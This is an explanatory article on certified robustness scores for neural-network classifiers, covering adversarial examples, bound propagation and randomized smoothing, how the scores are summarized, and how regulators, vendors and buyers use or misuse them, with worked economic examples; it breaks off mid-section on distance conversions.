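# Certified robustness scores as purchasing criteria and marketing claims

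## What a certified robustness score says

Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that a machine-learning model's output will stay the same when someone alters its input within a stated limit. A certified robustness score is the share of test inputs for which that guarantee holds. If an image classifier has a certified accuracy of 64% at a limit of 2/255, then for 64% of the test images, it gives the right label and there is a proof that changing each pixel by up to 2/255 of the brightness range cannot change that label. Researchers devised these scores to compare their methods, but vendors can also use them in advertising, and buyers or regulators can require a minimum score.

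Goodhart's law, which comes from a 1975 remark by the economist Charles Goodhart, says that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people are rewarded for the measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, explains that optimizing for a stand-in widens whatever small gap lay between it and the real goal. The way to find that gap in a certified score is to examine how the score is calculated.

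### Adversarial examples and threat models

The scores exist because changes too small to see can fool a neural network. The standard example comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They took a picture of a panda and shifted every value in it up or down by 0.007 on the internal scale of GoogLeNet, a classifier trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet. That shift corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The picture still looked like the same panda, but GoogLeNet labelled it a "gibbon", as the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) recounts. An input altered on purpose to cause an error is called an adversarial example.

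For each value in the picture, Goodfellow and colleagues computed whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's error, then shifted it in that direction. They argue that this works because a network behaves largely like a weighted sum of its inputs. A photograph has many inputs, so tiny changes that all push the output the same way add up to a large change. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, which is why people rarely run into adversarial examples by accident.

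The weakness is still there more than a decade later. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on certifiable networks, describes it as present in a great many trained networks. *T-VSS* (2026), a paper on defending models that combine images and text, starts from the finding that these newer models are also highly vulnerable.

An attacker with no restrictions could replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon, and no classifier should resist that change. A claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) lists the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities as its parts. For a certificate, capabilities are nearly all that matters, because the guarantee covers every change within the limit, no matter who finds it or how much they know about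 the model.

The limit is usually a distance between the original input and the altered one, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) defines the two distances that matter most here. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single value, so a limit of 8/255 lets the attacker alter every pixel by at most 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The L2 distance is the ordinary Euclidean one, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An L2 limit lets the attacker make a big change in one place or small changes in many. For example, a limit of 1.0 allows a change of the full 255 steps to one pixel, 80 steps to each of ten pixels, or 8 steps to each of a thousand.

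A certificate at the customary L-infinity limit does not establish robustness at the customary L2 limit, or vice versa, although a brochure might describe both as "certified robust". *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust models introduced by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), uses limits of 8/255 for L-infinity and 0.5 for L2 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels, three colours). Changing all of them by 8/255, which the L-infinity limit allows, produces an L2 distance of 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74, more than three times the L2 limit. Raising a single number by 0.5 stays within the L2 limit but is about sixteen times the L-infinity limit. Carlini and colleagues call threat models of this type highly limited as descriptions of real attackers, but defend them because they are exact enough to support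 careful work on strong defences.

### From attacks to proofs

The obvious way to measure robustness is to attack the model and count how often the attack succeeds, but weak attacks can make a model look more robust than it is. This has happened often enough that researchers want another measure. In a well-known case, a training method called defensive distillation had cut the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then wrote three new attacks and succeeded on 100% of the images they tried.

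A certificate is a proof, or a statistical guarantee at a stated confidence, that no change within the threat model alters the model's output on a given input, so it does not depend on any particular attack. The certified radius is the size of the region around the input that the certificate covers. A verifier is software that takes a model, an input and a limit on how much the input may change, and tries to prove that the output cannot change within that limit. It is sound if everything it reports as proved is true. It is complete if, whenever the output can change, it produces a counterexample, meaning an altered input that changes the output. Most practical verifiers are designed to be sound but not complete, so they often return "unknown".

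### Bound propagation

One family of verifiers works by bound propagation, which means computing, layer by layer, the range of values the network can produce for all inputs in a region. The simplest version uses nothing but intervals, and a person can do it by hand on a small enough network. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025), in *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of training methods for certifiable networks, use the network

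y = 2 − ReLU(x1 + x2)

where ReLU is a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others alone. Suppose both inputs are normally 0 and the attacker may move each of them by up to 1, so that x1 and x2 can lie anywhere in [−1, 1]. Can the attacker make y negative?

```
x1 + x2          lies in  [-1, 1] + [-1, 1]  =  [-2, 2]
ReLU(x1 + x2)    lies in  ReLU([-2, 2])      =  [0, 2]
y                lies in  2 - [0, 2]         =  [0, 2]
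```

The answer is no. The value of y is at least 0 for all of the infinitely many inputs in the region, and we know this without testing any of them. In a real classifier, we bound the margin, which is the score of the predicted class minus the score of a rival class. If the lower bound on the margin is above zero for every rival, no change within the region can alter the label, and the input is certified.

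The intervals were exact here, but they are usually wider than the true range, and the excess accumulates over many layers. For example, a network might have two hidden units that both compute ReLU(x1 + x2), and its output might be the first unit minus half of the second. The true output is then half of ReLU(x1 + x2), which lies in [0, 1]. Interval arithmetic does not use the fact that the two units are always equal. It bounds the first by [0, 2] and half of the second by [0, 1], which gives [−1, 2] for the difference. The verifier cannot rule out a negative output, so it reports "unknown" even though the network is safe.

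Tighter methods require more computation. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) ranks interval arithmetic as the least computationally demanding verifier and places complete verifiers, which use branch-and-bound, at the other end. These split a problem into cases, such as one where a given ReLU passes its input through and one where it outputs zero, and bound each case separately. In the two-unit example, the split gives the answer immediately. In a large network the number of cases can grow enormously, and the general problem is NP-complete, so an efficient method for all networks is unlikely. Developers therefore often use certified training, in which they train the network from the start, typically by penalizing wide bounds, so that a verifier can prove its robustness.

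Brau and colleagues point out that a certificate can also come from a single run of the network, if the network's design guarantees that its scores change at most L times as fast as its input. L is called the network's Lipschitz constant. Under this guarantee, a large enough lead for the winning class cannot vanish within a short distance. For the L2 distance, the certified radius is the lead over the runner-up divided by √2·L. With L = 1 and scores of 3.0 and 2.0 for the top two classes, the radius is about 0.71. It is hard to build and train networks that have a small known L and still classify well.

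### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing uses only a network's inputs and outputs, whereas bound propagation has to track the computation through its layers. This is why randomized smoothing was the first method to produce certificates for classifiers of ImageNet size. The formula now in general use comes from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), which tightened the guarantees from earlier work.

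The idea is to replace the original classifier (the base classifier) with a new one that decides by majority vote. To classify a picture, make many copies of it, add random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each, run them all through the base classifier, and output the most common label. This new "smoothed" classifier has a property the base classifier lacks. If the share of noisy copies that get the winning label is p_A, and p_A is above one half, then no change with an L2 size below

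R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A)

can alter the smoothed classifier's output. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function: Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area to its left. It is 0 for p = 0.5, about 1.28 for 0.9 and about 2.33 for 0.99.

With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64. With p_A = 0.99, it is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. A nine-point increase in the percentage of noisy copies that agree nearly doubles the radius.

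When an attacker shifts the picture, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap. The attack does the most damage when the votes for the winning label are concentrated in the part of the old cloud that drops out. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst case is a base classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. Even then, a shift of size d leaves the winning label with a share of Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is smaller than the R given by the formula. They also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from the base classifier's vote shares alone.

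Knowing the runner-up's share of the votes as well as the top label's can give a larger certified radius. The full theorem uses both shares, and *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes that the formula using only the top label's share is a simplification that never gives a larger radius than the full one. If the top label gets 45% of the votes and the runner-up gets 20%, the simplified formula certifies no radius, while the full one gives a radius of about 0.18 at σ = 0.5.

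No one can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so in practice it is an estimate from a finite number of votes. The certification procedure runs like this:

1. Classify a small number of noisy copies (100 in the original experiments) and note the most common label.
2. Classify N fresh noisy copies and count how many get that label. The copies have to be fresh because a label picked for doing well in one sample will tend to look too strong in that same sample.
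3. From the count, compute a lower confidence bound on p_A, chosen so that the chance of overstating p_A is at most α.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the label and the radius. Otherwise abstain.

*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) describes N = 100,000 and α = 0.001 as the standard setting. With N that large, having to estimate p_A lowers the radius only slightly. If 90,000 of the 100,000 votes agree, they support a p_A of about 0.897, and the radius at σ = 0.5 falls from 0.64 to 0.63. N also limits the largest radius that can be certified. When all 100,000 copies agree, the radius is about 3.8σ, or 1.9 in this example. With a computing budget of only 100 copies, the same model could reach at most 0.75, even if all of them agreed.

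Certifying 50,000 ImageNet pictures with that much sampling takes over 1,500 GPU-hours, according to *RRISE* (2026), a paper on predicting radii without sampling. In the original ImageNet experiments, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per picture and certified a subsample of 500.

The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier. A customer who runs the base network once per picture to save time has no certificate, whatever score is on the data sheet.

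### From certificates to a score

A certificate concerns one input. To get from there to a score, evaluators run the procedure on a test set for which they know the right answers, and summarize. Suppose the test set has five pictures:

| Picture | Label correct? | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 1.16 |
| 2 | yes | 0.64 |
| 3 | yes | 0.20 |
| 4 | no | 0.90 |
| 5 | no | 0.00 |

Natural accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly, here 3 out of 5, or 60%. Certified accuracy at a radius is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate of at least that radius. At 0.5 it is 40%, since pictures 1 and 2 qualify, and at 1.0 it is 20%. The average certified radius (ACR) is the mean radius over the test set, with misclassified inputs counted as zero, which here is (1.16 + 0.64 + 0.20 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 0.40. ACR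 is attractive because it doesn't depend on a choice of radius, but Sun and colleagues define it mainly to argue that the field should drop it.

The certificate for Picture 4 is valid, even though the picture has a wrong label and a sizeable radius. As Brau and colleagues stress, certification establishes that a prediction is stable, so if the model is confidently wrong, the certificate guarantees that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025), a paper critical of how researchers present certificates, gives the extreme case of a classifier that always outputs the same class with a vote share of 0.75. At σ = 0.5, every input gets a radius of 0.34. Certified accuracy deals with this by requiring the right label, so the constant classifier would score 10% on a balanced ten-class test set. But nobody supplies the right label once the model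 is in use. A certificate on a live input therefore guarantees only stability, and it cannot be used to tell a clean input from one that an attacker has already altered.

A certified accuracy without its radius means very little. The ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues show how quickly it falls. For each of four L2 radii, the table has the figure of whichever classifier did best there:

| Noise level σ of the classifier | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy where it did best |
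|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% at radius 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 57% | 37% at radius 1.0, and 19% at radius 2.0 |
| 1.00 | 44% | 12% at radius 3.0 |

Each row is a separate classifier, because the noise level σ is a design choice. More noise makes large radii possible but lowers accuracy on unaltered photographs. A vendor who wants a good figure at radius 3.0 has to ship a product that mislabels more than half of those photographs.

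### Certified, true and adversarial accuracy

What a buyer would presumably like to know is the true robust accuracy: the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every change the threat model allows. Croce and colleagues note that computing it exactly is in general intractable, so evaluators approach it from both sides. Certified accuracy is one side. The other is adversarial accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after a chosen set of attacks. For the same model, test inputs and threat model, and with a sound verifier,

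certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ adversarial accuracy.

The left-hand inequality holds because a sound verifier never certifies an input that an attacker could flip, though it may miss inputs that are in fact safe. The right-hand one holds because each successful attack exposes an input that is definitely not robust, while the attacks may miss others. For randomized smoothing the left-hand side carries a statistical qualification. Each radius may be wrong with a probability of up to 0.001, so on a test set of 10,000 pictures one should allow for up to ten false certificates on average. (Verifiers can also have bugs, in which case the left-hand inequality fails outright.)

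How much the two sides pin down varies a lot. Mao and colleagues trained the same network architecture with several methods and measured all three accuracies on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity limit of 2/255:

| Training method | Natural | Certified | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP (certified training with intervals) | 67.49% | 55.99% | 56.10% |
| MTL-IBP (intervals mixed with attacks) | 78.82% | 64.41% | 67.69% |
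| PGD (attacks only) | 88.67% | about 0% | 72.41% |

For the network trained purely with intervals, the true robust accuracy lies in a range about a tenth of a percentage point wide. For MTL-IBP, the range is just over three points wide. The network trained against attacks has the best adversarial accuracy of the three, but its certified accuracy is about zero because the verifier could not settle any of the first ten pictures within 1,000 seconds each. Its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from almost zero to 72%. It may well be the most robust network in the table, but nobody can prove it, and a buyer who ranks by certified accuracy will put it last.

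The ordering also affects sellers' incentives. A seller that uses weak attacks to test its own model gets a flattering number, because they raise adversarial accuracy, whereas weak verification lowers certified accuracy and so hurts the seller. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Adibi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a network that reads handwritten digits. One verifier on its own certified 22% of the inputs, partly because it often failed to finish. Running a faster verifier first and using the slower one only on the remaining inputs raised the figure for the same network to 36%, against an upper bound of 48%, and cut the running time from 156 minutes to 72.

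## How a certified score becomes a reason to buy

Sellers have a commercial reason to pursue certified accuracy only if people use it to buy, advertise or regulate. As of late 2026, this mostly hasn't happened yet. None of the laws and standards described below sets a minimum certified robustness score. A private contract may set one, but companies seldom publish such terms. There is already a legal duty to be robust, though it specifies no minimum score, and sellers of AI software already advertise with words like "provable".

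### A legal duty without a number

Article 15 of the EU's 2024 AI Act comes closest to a legal requirement. It requires "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" (European Commission, *Article 15*). *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) notes that a provider that breaches its obligations risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Lawmakers have postponed the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring, credit and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I, such as machinery and medical devices (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*).

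Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, but Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) object in *Lost in Vagueness* that it contains no parameters, metrics or acceptability thresholds. The Act leaves these to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. When Tamponi and colleagues wrote, the EU had adopted only one international standard on robustness, a general overview of ways to assess neural networks. They don't want a single threshold for every system, because a self-driving car has to withstand adversarial attacks, whereas an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus may have no attacker to worry about.

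Owotogbe and colleagues, who reviewed 74 publications and surveyed 128 practitioners, also reject a single fixed procedure for robustness audits. They want a robustness claim to specify the system, the behaviour it must maintain, the minimum level of that behaviour, and the conditions under which the claim applies. "At least 60% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity limit of 2/255" fits that description, while "certified robust" alone omits the minimum level and the conditions.

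The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) provides a methodology for proving the robustness of neural networks. It covers how to choose and apply formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that a system has a stated property, but does not specify how robust a network should be. Its conditions for comparing models probably matter most to a buyer. The networks must perform the same task, and the evaluator must use the same domain of inputs and prove the same objective. A vendor whose network scores 64% at a limit of 2/255 therefore cannot claim to have beaten a rival whose network scores 35% at 8/255.

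The standard also warns that a proof about one test image does not extend to other images. Proofs that cover every possible input are easier to specify when each input has its own meaning, as in the standard's example of air traffic collision avoidance, where the inputs are quantities like distance and speed. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning asks applicants to verify that a trained model is stable and robust, and treats formal methods as one possible way to do so, but it likewise sets no numerical threshold.

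Some researchers have proposed ways to supply the missing number. In *Governance-as-Code* (2026), a scheme for automating compliance checks, the pass rate that a system has to reach is

required rate = max(floor, claimed rate − tolerated drop)

The claimed rate is the robustness level in the provider's own technical documentation, and the floor comes from a published benchmark or a future standard. Suppose the floor is 80% and the tolerated drop is 5 points. A provider that claimed 90% must measure at least 85%, while one that claimed 80% must measure at least 80%. The rule usefully discourages exaggeration, but a cautious provider will document the lowest claim it can get away with and have its sales team quote the larger number.

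*Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying failure rates, starts from the fact that neither Article 15 nor Article 9, on risk management, specifies the form the evidence must take. Once regulators have set thresholds, courts could come to recognize a certified failure rate as a benchmark. Companies would then have a motive to buy certified models for protection in lawsuits, which has little to do with attackers. The proposal requires that someone first state the threshold publicly and be able to defend it to the people the system affects.

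### An advertised 99%

Advertising has moved faster than regulation. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a product named Automated Reasoning checks. A customer uploads a set of rules, such as an airline's refund policy, and language models translate them into formal logic. When a chatbot answers a question about refunds, language models translate the answer too, and a solver checks whether it follows from the rules. Only the solver's check is a proof. The product is a well-documented case of a company using a single number to sell a partly formal guarantee, although it doesn't provide certified robustness in the sense of the previous section.

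AWS launched Automated Reasoning checks in August 2025 with a blog post titled *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025). The post also offered "provable assurance" in detecting hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up. A shorter notice, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), claimed "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". AWS was still advertising "up to 99% accuracy" in June 2026, in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). The launch post doesn't define the figure, and "up to" is compatible with any lower result.

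The product's developers are much more precise in their research paper. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, report a measure they call soundness, which is 1 minus the number of wrong approvals divided by the number of all decisions. They ran the product three times on each of 563 question-and-answer pairs, with rules that no human had corrected after translation, and compared it with other methods. One of these was SelfCheckGPT, which looks for inconsistencies between several responses:

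| Measure | Automated Reasoning checks | SelfCheckGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | 99.4% | 93.0% |
| Share of correct answers approved (recall) | 14.9% | 86.3% |
| Share of approvals that were right (precision) | 94.4% | 89.2% |
| Share of all decisions that were right (accuracy) | 42.4% | 83.8% |

The advertised 99% is probably the soundness figure, although AWS does not say so in its announcements. Ordinary accuracy in this test was 42.4%. The product approved about one in seven correct answers, and about one in eighteen of its approvals was wrong.

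Soundness can be this high because every refusal counts as a decision without a wrong approval. A checker that refused everything would score 100%. The score also depends on how many of the incoming answers are wrong. If only 1% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, a checker that approves everything scores 99%. An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure "rewards abstention and is incomplete on its own", so they report recall next to it.

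They also have a reasonable case for the product. In a bank or a hospital, a wrong approval can do far more harm than an unnecessary referral to a human. The solver's feedback also helps the chatbot revise refused answers. On rules from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. In a separate test with an airline's refund policy, several hours of human correction raised recall from 25% to 45.5%, with no wrong approvals in 62 cases. A bank might therefore be right to buy the product, but to decide, it needs to know how many good answers the product will refuse, and it cannot work that out from the 99% figure.

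The guarantee also has different limits from the ones advertised. AWS explains in its product documentation, *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, that a "valid" verdict covers only the parts of a text that the translated rules have variables for. Its example is a student who says he can hand in homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. If the rules have no variable for whether a note is fake, the checker may well return "valid".

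### How authorities have treated accuracy claims

American authorities have acted against AI accuracy claims under general consumer-protection law, which does not require any AI standard. In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarizes patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. The attorney general concluded that the figure was likely inaccurate and may have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by the figure, according to Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement*.

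To show with 95% confidence that severe hallucinations occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000 summaries, a company would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find none. If it found any, it would need a larger sample. A hospital that wanted to confirm the rate for itself would have to check just as many.

Pieces paid nothing, but according to Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024), it agreed that for five years it would either clearly disclose what any metric in its marketing means and how it is calculated, or hire an independent auditor. The equivalent for certified robustness would be to print the distance, the limit, the test set and the verification method next to the percentage. Requiring this would remove most of the ambiguity described so far, but the settlement binds only one company, and a hospital manager may not know how to interpret "L-infinity,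 2/255".

In the second case, the seller applied a number too widely. In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against Workado, which sold a tool for telling AI-written text from human writing. Workado advertised the tool as 98% accurate and said it was developed on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC alleged that the underlying model worked effectively only on academic writing, and independent testing on general text found 53% accuracy, little better than guessing. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* reports that the Commission approved the final order on 28 August 2025. The order forbids Workado to make claims about its detectors without competent and reliable evidence, and the terms the FTC published also require the company to keep that evidence and notify eligible customers.

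Neither case involved a proof. A vendor with a sound certificate would presumably have "competent and reliable evidence" for its exact claim, so a complaint would have to concern what buyers took the claim to mean. If a security company advertised a camera system as "certified robust" because of a score on small photographs at 2/255, the FTC could argue, as it did with Workado, that customers would expect the score to hold for their own use of the product. It is hard to predict whether a court would agree.

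### Why buyers rely on a signal

Buyers who rely on a certified score they can't interpret usually do so because they would otherwise have no information at all. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) is the classic account of a market in which sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. Suppose half of the models on sale are safe and worth $100,000 to a buyer, half are unsafe and worth $40,000, and buyers can't tell which is which. They will offer at most the average, $70,000. If a safe model costs $80,000 to make, its makers will leave the market, and only unsafe models will remain.

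A signal can fix this market. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Michael Spence showed that a signal separates good sellers from bad ones if it is sufficiently cheaper for the good ones to get. In the example, a certificate that convinces buyers raises the price from $40,000 to $100,000. If the certificate costs the maker of a safe model $15,000 and the maker of an unsafe model $75,000, only makers of safe models will get it, and buyers can trust it without understanding how it works. If makers of unsafe models can get it for $20,000, they will all get it too, and buyers can no longer use it to identify safe models.

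Certified accuracy partly passes this test. If the verifier is sound, a model whose answers an attacker can mostly flip within the stated limit can't get a high certified accuracy at that limit, however much its maker spends. The hospitals that bought from Pieces had no such protection. But certified accuracy separates models whose robustness somebody can prove from models whose robustness nobody can prove. Mao and colleagues' attack-trained network resisted attacks best but had almost no certified accuracy, so a market that relied on certificates would treat its maker like the maker of a lemon.

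Nearly all sellers would publish their scores even if no law required it, according to an argument that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom made in separate 1981 papers. For example, four vendors might have certified accuracies of 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%, which each can prove at no cost. If they all stay silent, buyers assume the average, 50%, so the vendors with 80% and 60% gain by publishing. Buyers then assume 30% for the other two, so the vendor with 40% publishes too. Only the worst vendor has nothing to gain, and buyers can infer its quality from its silence.

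The argument assumes that buyers treat a vendor's silence as bad news. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in a laboratory experiment, *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), and found that people were not suspicious enough of what others withheld, so those who withheld unfavourable information benefited. The argument also assumes that buyers know the vendor has a score to hide. Certified robustness can be measured with two common distances, any number of limits, and different test sets. A vendor that publishes an L-infinity score but no L2 score may be hiding a bad result or may never have run the test. Even when every score is disclosed, a vendor can give the flattering one more prominence, as when the 99% appeared in AWS's advertisements and the 14.9% in the developers' paper.

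Mandatory disclosure is the usual remedy. Article 13 of the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to state, in the instructions for use, the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity they have tested for. Until there is a common metric, however, each provider can meet this requirement with whichever measure makes its product look best.

### Paying for the part that shows

Even if the score is true, every vendor publishes it, and buyers pay more for a higher one, buyers may still end up with a worse product. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explain why in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, a worker divides time among several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. When the employer raises the pay for a measured task, the worker gives up more pay by spending time on the others, and so does less of them. If the employer also needs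 the unmeasured work, the best contract may reward the measured task only weakly, or pay a fixed wage. Their example is teachers whose pay depends on test scores, and who may neglect curiosity and creative thinking in favour of what is on the test.

In this theory, the problem remains even when the measured task is measured perfectly. Certified scores therefore don't avoid it, because a seller can still stop doing other work to get the proof. The usual defence of these scores, that a proof is much harder to fake than a benchmark result, may be right but doesn't address this problem.

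A small example gives an idea of the sizes. A seller has 10 units of effort to divide between certified effort c, which goes into robustness that a verifier can prove, and uncertified effort u, which goes into everything else that keeps the product safe, such as testing it on realistic attacks or monitoring it after release. Safety is

S = √c + √u

The square roots stand for diminishing returns, so the first unit of either kind of work adds more safety than the tenth. Splitting the 10 units evenly gives the most safety, √5 + √5, or 4.47. If buyers pay only for the certified part, the seller puts all 10 units there and safety is √10, or 3.16. The certified part rises by 41%, from 2.24 to 3.16, but total safety falls by 29%.

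Buyers in real markets will rarely pay for nothing but the score. A seller who ships an unsafe product may lose customers or face a lawsuit. If the certified part earns the seller w times as much as the uncertified part, the seller maximizes w√c + √u and chooses c/u = w². This gives the following results:

| What buyers pay for | Effort (certified / uncertified) | Certified part | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
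| Both parts equally | 5 / 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| Certified part counts double | 8 / 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| Certified part counts triple | 9 / 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| Certified part only | 10 / 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

Safety falls by 11% when the certified part counts triple and by 29% when the buyer pays for the certified part alone, so most of the harm comes from that last step. This result depends on the square root, which makes the first bit of uncertified effort extremely valuable. That seems a fair assumption for something like security testing, where the first day tends to turn up the worst problems. If so, a buyer can give a certified score a good deal of weight without much damage, provided the contract still pays for the uncertified part in some other way.

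The effect can also reverse, because a reward for safety work may persuade a seller to do more than the 10 units of effort the example assumes. If all the effort goes into the certified part, total effort has to exceed 20 units before safety beats the original 4.47. If the certified part only counts double, a little over 11 units is enough. In Akerlof's market, buyers can't see safety, so nobody gets paid for it. A seller there might spend only 2 units on safety, evenly split, for a total safety of 2.00. A crude reward that draws 10 units into the certified part would raise that by 58%. A certified score is therefore most likely to help where sellers were neglecting safety and to hurt where conscientious sellers were already doing a balanced job.

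It also matters whether certified work helps the uncertified part. If each unit of certified effort helped that part as much as a quarter of a unit of uncertified effort, putting everything into certification would be about as good as an even split, with a safety of 4.74 either way. The evidence on small image classifiers does not look encouraging. In the comparison by Mao and colleagues, the network with the best certified accuracy was less accurate than the attack-trained one on both unaltered and attacked pictures, so the two kinds of robustness competed, at least in that experiment.

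### How buyers read "guaranteed"

Holmström and Milgrom's argument concerns the seller's effort. Cullen and colleagues make a related argument about the buyer's. In their view, the phrases "certified guarantee" and "certified defense" strongly suggest an absolute improvement in security, and a company that believes its model is certifiably robust may see no need for other security measures. They conclude that certificates may at present provide more "security theater than actual security", meaning measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. (Their technical reasons for thinking that the guarantee is narrower than it sounds belong to the next section.)

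They add that buyers who want to look beyond the label have little information to help them. A buyer can't interpret a certified radius of 2 without knowing how far apart the inputs in that application usually are. All the legitimate inputs might lie within a distance of 2 of each other, or none might be that close to another. Researchers also seldom compare how much computation different certification methods need in a form that buyers could use. Cullen and colleagues expect that for smaller organizations, having certificates on file may be enough to satisfy an auditor. The certificates would then serve the buyer's purpose even if they never stopped an attack.

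Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that partial protection is still worth having. But they argue that the false sense of security it creates can draw attention away from other defences and make developers complacent about improving the model.

Whether buying a certified model makes a company safer depends on how much the company then relaxes its other defences. Suppose its existing defences, such as monitoring and human review, catch half of all attacks. It then buys a certified model that stops 40% of attacks outright. If the other defences still catch half of the remainder, only 30% of attacks succeed. If the company switches them off, 60% succeed, which is worse than before. The company is better off as long as its other defences catch more than one in six of the attacks that reach them, a third of their former rate.

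Cullen and colleagues do not measure how careless buyers of certified models become. They call for research on how the presentation of certificates affects users' expectations, and point to similar studies of privacy guarantees. Older research on car safety gives some reason for optimism. Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had responded to mandatory safety equipment by driving more dangerously, enough to cancel the benefit, but later research mostly found that more dangerous driving offset only part of it. This evidence may not carry over to certified models, because drivers have some feel for the risks of driving, while the buyer of an image classifier may have no comparable experience to correct a mistaken belief about what "certified" covers.

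Cullen and colleagues warn that non-technical decision-makers in industries that rely on AI may misread or overestimate a certificate unless a clear statement of its limits comes with it. This is a reason not to delay clearer explanations until ordinary customers arrive, even if researchers are writing for other researchers who know what an L2 radius is. The Pieces case supports this view. The customers in that case were four major Texas hospitals, and according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), the company's accuracy claims led them to hand over their patients' data.

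## Certifying a narrower threat than the buyer faces

A seller can raise a certified score without changing the model. Someone has to choose the distance metric, the radius, the kinds of change to allow, the test inputs, and the part of the product to certify before running a proof. A seller who makes these choices alone will be tempted to choose settings that favor its model. The buyer can then end up with a valid certificate for a threat it doesn't face.

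### The distance

A certificate in one distance implies a certificate in every other distance, usually a much weaker one. Cullen and colleagues give the conversion. Let d be the number of values in the input. If no change with an Lp size below r_p can alter the output, then no change with an Lq size below

r_q = min(d^(1/q − 1/p), 1) × r_p

can alter it either. To go from L2 to L-infinity, set p = 2 and let q be infinite, so that 1/q is zero and the factor becomes 1/√d. As in the earlier CIFAR-10 calculation, moving all d values by t gives an L2 distance of t√d, and the certificate covers this change as long as t√d stays below the certified radius.

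A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values, and √3072 is about 55.4. An L2 radius of 0.5 therefore guarantees an L-infinity radius of only 0.5/55.4, or about 2.3/255, while the customary L-infinity limit is 8/255. The guarantee shrinks further as pictures get larger. ImageNet classifiers usually take 150,528 values:

| Certified L2 radius | L-infinity guarantee, CIFAR-10 | L-infinity guarantee, ImageNet |
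|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 0.33/255 |
| 1.0 | 4.6/255 | 0.66/255 |
| 2.0 | 9.2/255 | 1.3/255 |
| 3.0 | 13.8/255 | 2.0/255 |

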